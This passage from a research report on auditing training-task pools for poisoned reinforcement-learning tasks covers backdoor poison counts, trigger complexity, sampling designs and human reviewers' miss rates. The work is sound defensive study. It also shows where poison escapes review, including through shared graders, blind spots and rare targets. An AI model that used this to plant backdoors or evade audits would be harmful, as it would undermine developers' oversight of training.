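*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar trend in small-scale fine-tuning. Creating a reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no more than 15 in a 7-billion-parameter model. If 15 poisoned tasks were also enough in reinforcement learning, an auditor would have to read a random 18% of the pool to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

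The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on training settings. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, cut the number needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. The developer chooses the learning rate, so an auditor could at least ask whether it is unusually high.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count because the model attempts each task many times. Guo and colleagues made five passes through their training set, with eight attempts at each task per pass, so their 200 poisoned tasks produced 8,000 attempts. Poisoning with 200 tasks might be harder if a developer uses each task only once, and easier if the model makes 64 attempts at a task, as in Nvidia's training of Nemotron-Cascade 2. Guo and colleagues did not vary the number of passes or attempts, so their results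 cannot show whether tasks or attempts are the right thing to count.

Their pools were also small. In the mathematics experiment, about one task in 41 was poisoned, while 200 in a pool of a million would be one in 5,000. Souly and colleagues showed that poisoning still works in pretraining at much lower proportions, but a pretraining document gives the model the bad text to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the bad behaviour itself before the grader can reward it. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with the same 200 tasks in a pool of 100,000 or more.

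### Could it need more?

An attacker with a more complicated aim may need far more poisoned items. While 250 documents were enough to produce gibberish, all five runs with that number in the experiments by Hu and colleagues had a success rate of zero. With 2,500 documents, 0.0005% of the training text, their largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. This figure comes from a single training run with the less effective trigger, and the attack succeeded slightly less often in a run with twenty times as much poison, so the figure mainly shows that the attack still worked occasionally.

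A complicated trigger also raises the number needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers made of up to ten pieces of text that must all appear together. With ten pieces, most runs had still not learned the backdoor accurately after 10,000 examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used a training file of about 60,000 examples to instil a more complex hidden behaviour, compared with fewer than 1,000 for a simple backdoor.

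Sampling works well against attacks of this size. If an attack needed 2,500 poisoned tasks in a pool of 100,000, a random sample of 120 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random spot checks are therefore much better at catching elaborate backdoors than simple ones, at least if reviewers can recognise both equally well.

The arrangement of the poisoned examples also makes some difference. Training software processes examples in batches and updates the model's weights after each batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. In their fine-tuning experiments, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. Developers who shuffle their tasks would spread them this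 way, so an attacker probably doesn't need to control the order.

Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, which might force an attacker to use more poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. In another test, 100 examples that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the opposite of the hidden behaviour cut the success rate to below 30%, but a developer would have to guess the behaviour before writing such examples.

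Counting on this effect would be risky. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model had a 92% success rate after the first stage of clean training and 93% after the last. Backdoors from reinforcement learning may also be harder to remove. Guo and colleagues tried a cleaning method that briefly retrains a model on 100 clean examples. It reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted through fine-tuning from 79% to 24%, but reduced the rate for one planted through reinforcement learning only from 69% to 61%. Reinforcement learning also often comes near the end of training, so little clean training may follow it.

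For a simple backdoor, 200 poisoned tasks is the best-supported working figure, since it comes from actual reinforcement learning tasks. That number worked, but a smaller one might have too. A developer that wants some protection against a smaller attack could plan for 50, which would mean reading about four times as many tasks.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a theoretical limit on how much poisoned data any defence can tolerate. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs m clean examples to make a particular prediction correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can ensure the correct prediction if more than about N/m of them are poisoned, to within a constant factor. If m is 100, the limit is roughly 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 10,000 and roughly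 10,000 in a set of a million.

The reasoning behind it resembles the arithmetic of spot checks. If N/m of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of m examples will contain one poisoned example on average. If m examples are just enough to learn the task, a learner trained on that many cannot be expected to get only clean data.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified problems. In one, a learner has to match k groups of inputs to k labels, and can already tell which inputs belong together. The number of clean examples it needs is roughly proportional to k. An attacker who corrupts a share of the training set proportional to 1/k can reduce any learner to guessing. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows what clean data looks like and can remove examples as well as insert them. It also applies to one prediction at a time, because some predictions are harder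 to learn than others.

The conjecture is compatible with the experiments. It concerns the best possible defence, for which the tolerable amount of poison grows with the training set. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed amount was enough for an attack at any size, but they used ordinary training with no defence, which can fail far below that limit.

If the conjecture is true, one defence would come close to the limit. It splits the training set into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote, so a poisoned example can corrupt only one vote. More clean data allows more voters, which means the attacker has to poison more examples to change the result. Wang and colleagues tested this on small image datasets. Using it for large language models would mean training many of them, each on a fraction of the tasks, which seems far too expensive at present.

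The limit may also be low for backdoors. A model sees almost no clean examples that contain the attacker's trigger, so it could need an enormous amount of clean data to learn the right response to the trigger. In the conjecture's terms, m would be very large, and N/m could be small even for a huge pool. In either case, a developer that uses ordinary training should not expect extra clean tasks to dilute the poison, and its auditors will have more tasks to read.

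## What should count as one item in the sample?

The sample sizes so far are for an auditor who draws individual tasks from the whole pool. The auditor could instead draw suppliers, environments, graders or rollouts. This choice can matter more than sample size, because poisoned tasks may come in groups.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 tasks consists of 50 environments with 200 tasks each. A dishonest contractor built one of the environments and poisoned all 200 of its tasks. Reviewers again recognise every poisoned task they examine (s = 1).

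### Individual tasks or whole environments

An auditor who draws 149 tasks at random has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned task. The poisoned tasks are all in one place, but that doesn't affect the chance of missing them, which depends only on the total number of tasks (N), the number poisoned (D) and the number drawn (n).

Alternatively, the auditor might pick three environments at random and read everything in them. That means reading 600 tasks, four times as many as before, though a reviewer who has learned how an environment works can read its other tasks faster. The audit succeeds only if the poisoned environment is one of the three, which has a 3/50 chance, or 6%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 48 of the 50 environments.

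Drawing whole groups like this is called cluster sampling. In two-stage sampling, the auditor draws some groups and reads only some of the items in each. The table compares several plans, first with all 200 poisoned tasks in one environment and then with four poisoned tasks in each environment.

| What the auditor reads | Tasks read | P, all poison in one environment | P, four poisoned tasks in each |
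|---|---|---|---|
| 149 random tasks | 149 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 whole environments | 600 | 6% | 100% |
| 10 tasks from each of 15 environments | 150 | 30% | 96% |
| 1 task from every environment | 50 | 100% | 64% |
| 3 tasks from every environment | 150 | 100% | 95% |

Reading whole environments is certain to catch the poison if every environment contains some, but the auditor can't know that beforehand. Reading three tasks from every environment is the safest plan here. It does as well as the random draw against evenly spread poison and is certain to catch a fully poisoned environment. This is stratified sampling, with each environment as a stratum. The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for inspecting plant shipments, suggests it where pests are likely to be clustered.

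Reviewers have to learn more environments when the sample is spread out, since the 149 random tasks come from about 48 of them. Reviewers still finish sooner than they would with three whole environments, unless learning an environment takes longer than reading about ten tasks.

### The design effect

Statisticians measure the cost of clustering by the "design effect". Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define it as the variance of an estimate under the plan actually used, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For two-stage samples, Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Cluster optimal sample size for Demographic and Health Surveys*, use the approximation

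design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items read in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the items in a cluster are. If they are no more alike than items from different clusters, ρ is about 0. If they are identical, it is 1.

In the example, either all the tasks in an environment are poisoned or none are, so ρ = 1. With 200 tasks read in each environment, the design effect is 200 and the effective sample size is 600/200 = 3, so the auditor learns as much from the 600 tasks as from three drawn independently. If 2% of the tasks in a pool are poisoned, three independent draws include a poisoned task with probability 1 − 0.98³, which is again 6%.

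Fruit inspectors deal with milder clustering. Border inspectors in New Zealand typically examine 600 items from a shipment, which should give them a 95% chance of detecting an infestation that affects 0.5% of the items. Barron (2006), in *Effects of aggregation on the probability of detecting infestations in fresh produce*, simulated such inspections for shipments of 360,000 banana bunches, packed 16 to a carton. Inspectors who drew 600 single bunches missed the infestation about 5% of the time, however clustered it was. When they instead examined every bunch in 38 cartons, again about 600 bunches, they missed it up to 21% of the time. The miss rate was highest when all the infested bunches were in one twentieth of the shipment.

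The design effect is only a rough guide to such results, because it describes the precision of an estimated percentage, not the chance of finding nothing. In Barron's worst case, the design effect is about 2.4, which gives an effective sample of roughly 250 bunches. A sample of that size would have a 29% chance of a miss, compared with 21% in the simulation.

Some auditors allow for clustering by enlarging the sample by a fixed percentage. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* calls for 20% more items in a two-stage sample. That may be enough when clustering is mild, but it would hardly help an auditor who reads whole environments. Going from 600 tasks to 720 would add only part of a fourth environment, so the chance of detection would still be at most 8%.

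### Shared graders, shared files and suppliers

Inspectors often open whole cartons so they can check the packaging too. Environments also have parts that all their tasks share, such as a database, a set of tools or a grader, and an auditor can treat each shared part as a separate item.

The IPPC recommends choosing the unit partly by how mobile the pest is. The unit may be an individual plant if the pest stays in place, or a carton if it moves around. By the same reasoning, the task is the right unit when the poison is in a single prompt or reference answer, and the grader is the right unit when the poison is in scoring code that 200 tasks use.

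If each of the 50 environments has one grader for all its tasks, the auditor can read all 50 graders. This is certain to include a poisoned one and takes a third as many reviews as the random draw of 149 tasks. The random draw would probably include a task that uses the poisoned grader, but the reviewer would see most graders several times and two or three not at all.

How much work this saves depends on what the tasks share. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, describes a typical case, with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 artificial environments. The tasks in an environment share a database and about 35 tools, but each task has its own checking function. An auditor could cover the shared parts with 1,000 reviews but would still have 10,000 checking functions to sample from. In coding, where an environment often holds a single task, reading every checking function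 may mean opening every task in the pool.

Reading graders doesn't catch poisoned prompts, so an auditor with 50 shared graders would do better to read all 50 and also sample a few tasks from each environment.

Suppliers are too few to sample. If one of eight suppliers is dishonest, an auditor who investigates two at random has only a 25% chance of picking it. It makes more sense to draw some tasks from every supplier and keep the results separate. The IPPC has inspectors do this with goods from different growers or packing facilities, so that they can trace a failed inspection to its source. In a single draw of 149 from the whole pool, a supplier of 500 tasks would have only about seven of them reviewed, too few to conclude much.

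### Reading rollouts

Poison that is hard to see in a task's files may be obvious in a rollout. For example, a reviewer might miss an obscure gap in a grader but notice when the model uses it to copy a password. The model may do this in only some attempts, though, so a reviewer can read a rollout from a poisoned task and see nothing wrong.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts tasks, environments and rollouts per task-environment pair as three separate quantities of training data. An auditor similarly needs to separate the number of tasks sampled, t, from the number of rollouts read per task, m. Let q be the share of a poisoned task's rollouts in which the poison shows.

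If the rollouts are independent, all m of them look clean with probability (1 − q)^m, so a poisoned task reveals itself with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. A randomly drawn task is poisoned with probability D/N. Multiplying the two gives the chance that any one task in the sample exposes the attack. The audit fails only if none of the t tasks does, so

P = 1 − [1 − (D/N)(1 − (1 − q)^m)]^t

This treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the sample is a small part of the pool. It also assumes that reviewers recognise the poison in every rollout where it shows.

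Suppose 2% of tasks are poisoned, the poison shows in a quarter of their rollouts, and the team has time to read 600 rollouts.

| Rollouts per task (m) | Tasks (t) | Chance that a poisoned task reveals itself | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 25% | 95% |
| 2 | 300 | 44% | 93% |
| 4 | 150 | 68% | 87% |
| 8 | 75 | 90% | 74% |

Reading one rollout from each of 600 tasks works best. A second rollout from the same task helps only if the task is poisoned and the first one didn't show it, and 98% of the tasks are clean. This matters because training software stores rollouts in groups by task. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, describes training with eight rollouts per task. A reviewer who reads all 600 rollouts in 75 of these groups has a one-in-four chance of missing the attack.

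The value of q probably changes during training. If the grader rewards the poisoned behaviour, later rollouts should show it more often. This makes them easier to audit, but by then the model has learned more of the behaviour.

### When several rollouts per task are better

The table leaves out the time a reviewer needs to understand a task before reviewing its rollouts. Household surveys require similar preparation. Interviewers have to travel to an area and list its households before they can interview anyone, so they normally interview several people there. Aliaga and Ren found that when reaching an area costs the same as 20 to 25 interviews, and its residents are about as alike as in a typical survey, the best number is 18 to 20 women per area.

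Let F be the time needed to understand a task, measured in rollout readings. Reading m rollouts from a task then costs F + m. When poison is rare, the best plan is close to the one with the highest chance of exposing a poisoned task per unit of time:

(1 − (1 − q)^m) / (F + m)

Let F be the fixed time spent reviewing each task, measured in multiples of the time it takes to read one rollout, and let q be the chance that any one rollout of a poisoned task reveals the poisoning, independently of the others. Reading two rollouts per task catches more poisoned tasks per hour, on average, than reading one if F is greater than q/(1 − q). If q = 0.25, that threshold is a third of the time it takes to read a rollout. Reading eight rollouts per task catches more than reading one if F is greater than about 1.7.

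For example, understanding a task might take 30 minutes and reading a rollout 10 minutes, so that F = 3. In 100 hours, a team could read one rollout from each of 150 tasks, for a detection probability of 53%. Reading four rollouts from each of 85 tasks would raise it to 69%, but reading eight from each of 54 tasks would raise it only to 62%. The best number of rollouts per task in this example is therefore between one and eight. That number falls as q rises, and if the poison shows in every rollout, there is no reason to read more than one per task.

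### Checking only where poison can enter

An auditor who knows where the poison must be needs to check only those places. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this helps when a client pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model on the client's data. The paper's system, AFTune, is meant to catch a company that secretly changes the data or skips some of the work.

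AFTune divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model over a few consecutive updates. During training, the company sends the client hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the values at the edges of each block. Afterwards, the client chooses which blocks to check. A protected area of a processor, which the company cannot tamper with, recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the record.

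In one example, the company replaces 10% of 2,048 training examples with poisoned ones, packed together to affect as few blocks as possible. The replacement is detectable only in the "input blocks", where the examples enter the model. Checking a random 20% of all blocks would catch it 35.9% of the time. Jin and colleagues put the chance of catching it at 97.8% for a client that checks only input blocks, at a rate of 10%.

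That 10% appears to mean a tenth of all blocks, not a tenth of the input blocks. The example has 16 input blocks, two of them poisoned, so checking a tenth of those would catch the attack only about one time in five. A tenth of all blocks is about 14, and checking that many input blocks covers around 85% of them, which does give a detection probability of about 98%. The client therefore does half as much checking as in the random 20% sample and is far more likely to catch the attack. Like the others here, these probabilities are calculated, not measured in trial audits.

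Smaller blocks also make detection more likely. With half as many updates in each block, the poisoned examples affect four input blocks instead of two, so a random 20% sample catches the same attack 59.0% of the time. Sampling individual tasks instead of whole environments helps an auditor in the same way.

Focusing on the likely places also helps when checking environments, but an attacker can poison an environment in more than one place. An auditor who checked only the prompts would be assuming that the attacker had used them.

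AFTune's near-certain recognition of replaced data doesn't carry over to tasks a developer buys. In AFTune, the client has hashes of its own original data, so any replaced example causes a mismatch. A developer that buys a task has no clean original to compare it with, so a reviewer has to judge whether the task looks right. A training run on data that a supplier had already poisoned would pass AFTune's checks, as long as the cloud company used exactly the data it received.

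### Giving more weight to tasks that teach more

Financial auditors often want to examine large payments more closely than small ones. A popular way to do this is monetary-unit sampling, in which the sampling unit is a single euro or dollar. In the procedure described in the European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), the auditor puts the payments in random order, keeps a running total, and selects euros at regular intervals from a random starting point. To draw 40 items from €10 million of spending, the auditor selects every 250,000th euro and examines the payment that contains it. A payment of €50,000 has a 20% chance of selection, and any payment over €250,000 is certain to be examined.

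For training tasks, the equivalent of money would be training weight, meaning how much a task changes the model. A simple measure is the number of rollouts in groups with differing rewards, since groups with identical rewards don't change the model. This number varies widely between tasks. *Rufus-Air* removed tasks that its model always or never solved, and after this and one other filter, only about 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks remained. An auditor who sampled the original 10,000 would have spent about 80% of the reviews on tasks that the model never trained on.

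Suppose 50 poisoned tasks in a pool of 10,000 each get four times as many useful rollouts as the average task. They are 0.5% of the tasks but account for 2% of the training weight. A simple random sample of 149 tasks has a 53% chance of including at least one of them, while 149 draws in proportion to training weight have a 95% chance.

Weighting can also make detection less likely. The European Commission notes that monetary-unit sampling is most useful when larger payments tend to contain larger errors. If 200 poisoned tasks each had a quarter of the average weight, a weighted sample would catch at least one of them 53% of the time, compared with 95% for a simple random sample. Experiments have not shown whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned tasks or on the number of attempts at them, so it is unclear which case is more realistic. An auditor could hedge by making 75 draws of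 each kind, which gives about an 85% chance of detection in both cases.

A weighted sample also over-represents heavily used tasks. If 5% of the sampled tasks have faults, the auditor has to correct for the weights before estimating what share of the whole pool has them.

The weights are known only once training is under way. Drawing rollouts at random from the training log then favors heavily used tasks automatically. Before training, a developer can estimate the weights from trial attempts, but some estimates will be wrong. Barber and Denain report that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, and that tasks a model never solves at first can become learnable after some training. A task that the model fails in every trial should therefore keep some chance of selection.

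## How often do human reviewers miss a problem they are looking at?

The sample sizes above assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned task they read. Experiments on code review suggest that real reviewers recognise far fewer. Roughly half of the programmers asked to look for security flaws in a short piece of code found each flaw. Among those not asked to look, only one in 33 found the harder of two flaws. These experiments used ordinary software, not poisoned training tasks, so an auditor has to use their recognition rates as an estimate or measure one.

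### Correcting the sample size

The chance that an audit catches any given poisoned task is s × n/N, so the task escapes with probability 1 − s × n/N. If reviewers miss each poisoned task independently of the others, the chance that all D of them escape is approximately this number to the power D, so

P ≈ 1 − (1 − s × n/N)^D

Setting the chance of a miss to b and solving for n gives

n = (N/s)(1 − b^(1/D))

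This is the IAEA's formula divided by the recognition rate, s, so halving s doubles the required sample size. The table shows the effect for 200 poisoned tasks in a pool of 10,000.

| Recognition rate (s) | P after reading 149 tasks | Tasks to read for P = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 297 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 595 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 1,487 |

A larger sample cannot always make up for a low recognition rate. If the auditor reads all 10,000 tasks in the pool, P is 1 − (1 − s)^D. With ten poisoned tasks and s = 0.25, that is 94%, just short of 95%.

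### Programmers reviewing code

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code online. The code was part of a program for managing employees' holidays and contained one of two security flaws. Eighty people reviewed a version that pasted text from the user straight into a database command, so an attacker could add commands of their own. This is SQL injection, a standard textbook flaw. The other 66 reviewed a version that let employees buy extra days off without checking that the number of days was positive, so an employee who "bought" a negative number would receive money.

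The participants knew only that the research was about code review. Of the 80 who reviewed code with the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Only 14 of the 66 (21%) who reviewed code with the negative number problem found it, although noticing it takes no special knowledge of security.

The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. This time 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. Some people could evidently spot the flaw but had been looking for something else. One said that at first they had mainly checked for good programming practices. Even after the hint, 60 of the 146 had not found the flaw.

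Some of the late finders might have found the flaw on a second reading without any warning, and the experiment had no unwarned group for comparison. A follow-up, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), fixed this by randomly assigning 150 participants to four groups. All of them reviewed the same 160 lines of code, which contained two flaws. The code wrote users' personal data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

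| Instructions | Participants | Found the log flaw | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers recognized sabotage far more often when a sentence in their instructions told them to look for it. At a recognition rate of 46%, a developer would need to sample about 320 tasks from the example pool, compared with about 4,900 at 3% (though the 3% is a very rough estimate, based on one success in 33). A developer that already has people checking tasks for quality therefore shouldn't count their work as a check for sabotage unless it has told them to look for it.

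The checklists didn't significantly improve detection, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws. This suggests that a list of known tricks may do little to raise s, especially since an attacker may well use one that isn't on the list.

Experience doesn't guarantee good results either. In an earlier experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. In the holiday experiment, however, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the flaw.

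In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real reviews instead of staged ones. From about 405,000 reviews in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, they collected 516 in which a reviewer caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved code that later turned out to have one. Missed defects account for 42% of these cases, but this is not a miss rate, because they gathered the two groups by different methods and neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered yet.

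In the comparison, reviewers more often caught defects that a few lines of code reveal, such as a call to an unsafe function, than defects that become clear only when someone runs the code or understands a large part of the program. They were also more likely to miss defects in changes spread over many directories. Surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a defect. These findings matter for training tasks because a grader may look harmless until the reader knows what is in the environment's other files.

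AI models write much of the code in new tasks, and there is little evidence on how well people review such code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. That suggests each review takes more work, but it doesn't show how many defects reviewers miss.

### People reading rollouts

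Studies of people reading rollouts usually measure how often two readers agree, because the correct answers are seldom known. Agreement is only indirect evidence about s, since two readers can agree and both be wrong.

Reviewers almost always agree when they have clear criteria. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that operate computers, two specialists judged 216 rollouts against written criteria for each case and agreed on 210. Reviewers agree a little less often on whether an agent succeeded at a task. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students watched recordings of agents using phone apps, and pairs of them agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time.

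Agreement is much lower when readers have to say what went wrong. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people read 42 rollouts and marked which of 17 types of error each one contained. They agreed on 86.8% of these decisions, but mostly on ones where neither had marked an error. Only about 55% of the marks that either person made had a match from the other. Cohen's kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An audit for poison resembles this task more than the other two, because the reviewer has to notice something unusual without knowing what to look for.

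*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents small data-analysis problems with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on fresh data. Two AI models then judged whether each agent had cheated, and they agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. As a check, people labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. This sample was deliberately weighted towards difficult runs, especially ones on which the judges had disagreed. Excluding unclear cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 runs. Where the two judges agreed with each other, they still differed from the human label in 5 of 23 runs.

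These figures don't show who was right, and they would be too pessimistic for ordinary runs. But a competent attacker would try to produce hard cases, so an auditor should give these figures more weight than the 93.6%.

The judges had the most trouble with a problem whose correct answers were coin flips. An honest method could beat 50% only by luck, so the judges had to decide how much luck was believable. One found cheating in 11.7% of these runs and the other in 21.0%, with a kappa of 0.52. In all 41 runs where both found cheating, the evidence they relied on was in the record of the agent's steps and not directly visible in the code it submitted. Even a careful reviewer who read only the code would probably have missed it.

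### Rare problems are easier to miss

Reviewers in an audit will open many clean tasks for each poisoned one, and this may make them miss more of the poisoned ones. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, people look for a letter T among many Ls, or for a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), rarity alone can raise miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%.

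Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for saying "present" rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. This fits the explanation that people see as well as before but want more evidence before they say "present". The 1.8 may be too high, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices.

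If reviewers miss problems because their threshold for reporting them has risen, an audit manager can partly counter this by asking them to report weaker suspicions, though this will also produce more false alarms.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In experiments with road hazards and with cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people received this feedback. Task reviewers rarely receive it, because nobody knows the right answer, so the effect on them may be weaker. However, a team does get a kind of feedback if everything it suspects turns out to be an honest mistake, and it could easily learn to stop reporting its suspicions.

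Inserting known targets can help people miss fewer of the others. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search images for letters that were usually absent, and mixed in extra images that always contained a target. Most students were shown where the target had been after each extra image. In the last of four experiments, adding these images raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. Much of the benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, since some improvement remained even without feedback.

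The improvement was limited to the kinds of target that were inserted. In one experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, but some were given extra images that all contained the same letter. Those people got better at finding that letter but not the other. In another experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra images, which may explain the difference.

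### From letters to code

Caruso and colleagues' data come from letters, shapes, objects, luggage and medical images, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown. A person searching for a T knows exactly what it looks like, sees the whole image at once and decides within seconds, whereas a reviewer may spend half an hour on a task, has to work out what the code does, and doesn't know what form the poison takes.

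The direction seems more likely to carry over, because people in both kinds of work have to decide whether an oddity is worth reporting. Becker and colleagues also distinguish between never looking at a target and looking at it without recognising it. Both have close parallels in code, where a reviewer may never open the file that contains the poison, or may read the poisoned line and think it is fine.

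Prevalence is also a reason to treat the code experiments with caution. Every participant in Braz and colleagues' experiments reviewed a single change that always contained a flaw, so they had no chance to get used to finding nothing. After a hundred clean tasks, a reviewer might do worse than the 46% to 61% that participants achieved when told to look for security issues.

Most of the psychologists' experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, a range that includes the 2% in the example pool. Few went below 1%, so the experiments offer little guidance for a pool with 10 poisoned tasks in 10,000 (0.1%).

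### Is a second reader worth it?

Some misses are accidents. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator judged 60 rollouts and recorded three verdicts wrongly by pressing "n" instead of "y". A second reader would be unlikely to make the same slip on the same rollout. If two readers each recognise a poisoned task with probability s and their misses are independent, at least one recognises it with probability 1 − (1 − s)², which is 75% for s = 0.5.

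Even so, a second reader is usually a poor use of time in a spot check. In the example pool, reading 149 tasks twice gives a detection probability of 89%, while using the same 298 reviews to read different tasks gives 95%. As with a second rollout from the same task, a second look is wasted whenever the task is clean. A second reader becomes more useful as the auditor runs out of new tasks to draw.

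The calculation also overstates how much a second reader helps, because it assumes that the two readers' misses are independent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an Australian screening service where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The paper cites earlier laboratory work in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed.

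Chen and Howe tested an alternative that takes the same amount of work. One person instead of two read each image, and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, so their overall ability to tell images with a target from images without one stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. Their experiments used seven pairs of initial readers, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

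### Blind spots

The formula for P assumes that each poisoned task reviewers see gives them an independent chance to notice the attack. This fails if they cannot recognise the attacker's kind of poison at all. Suppose reviewers always recognise half of all kinds of poison and never recognise the other half, and an attacker uses one kind throughout, equally likely to come from either half. The average recognition rate is 0.5, and reviewers have a 50% chance of catching the attack whether they review one poisoned task or many. If they instead had an independent 50% chance of noticing each poisoned task, their chance of catching the attack would rise with each one they reviewed.

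| Tasks read (N = 10,000, D = 200) | P if misses are independent | P if reviewers are blind to half of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 78% | 48% |
| 297 | 95% | 50% |
| 595 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% |

If u is the chance that nobody on the team can recognise the kind of poison the attacker used, P cannot exceed 1 − u, however many tasks the auditor reads. In the right-hand column, reading 9,851 more tasks raises P by two percentage points.

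Reviewers' explanations in the code experiments suggest that both kinds of miss are common. Among people whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security issues, the most common explanation for missing the log flaw was that they had overlooked it. Most of those who missed the use of MD5 said they lacked the knowledge or experience. Someone who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe will miss it in every task.

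A blind spot that only some reviewers have is easier to deal with. Even after a warning, only 21 of 66 people (32%) had found the negative-number flaw. Suppose that 32% of reviewers can always recognise a certain poison and the rest never can. If one reviewer reads a sample of 595 tasks, the audit has at most a 32% chance of success, because that reviewer may be one who can't recognise the poison. If ten reviewers read about 60 tasks each, the chance rises to about 92% for the same number of reviews. Dividing a sample among many people is therefore better than giving it all to one, at least if they have different backgrounds, because ten people with the same training may share a blind spot.

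Reviewers also miss some problems because of how they review. Paul and colleagues found that reviewers often missed defects that show only when the code runs, and a team that only reads files will have this weakness however many reviewers it has. Running the task, or reading a few rollouts along with the files, could reveal poison that sampling more tasks would not.

### Measuring s with planted defects

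A developer can estimate its own reviewers' recognition rate by planting defects and counting how many they find. Airports already test X-ray screeners in a similar way. Their machines insert fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, notify the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test, and record each screener's results. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

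For a task audit, someone outside the review team would copy some clean tasks and add a flaw that resembles sabotage to each copy, such as a grader that gives full reward to any answer containing a certain nonsense word. They would then mix the copies into the reviewers' queue, keep a private list of them, and keep them out of the training pool. The share of altered copies that reviewers recognise is the estimate of s.

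Twenty planted defects give only a rough estimate of the recognition rate. For each result, the table shows the range of recognition rates compatible with it at 95% confidence, and the sample size needed in the example pool at each end of that range.

| Found out of 20 | Estimate of s | 95% range | Tasks to read for P = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 9% to 49% | 300 to 1,720 |
| 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% | 200 to 550 |
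| 15 | 75% | 51% to 91% | 160 to 290 |
| 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% | 150 to 180 |

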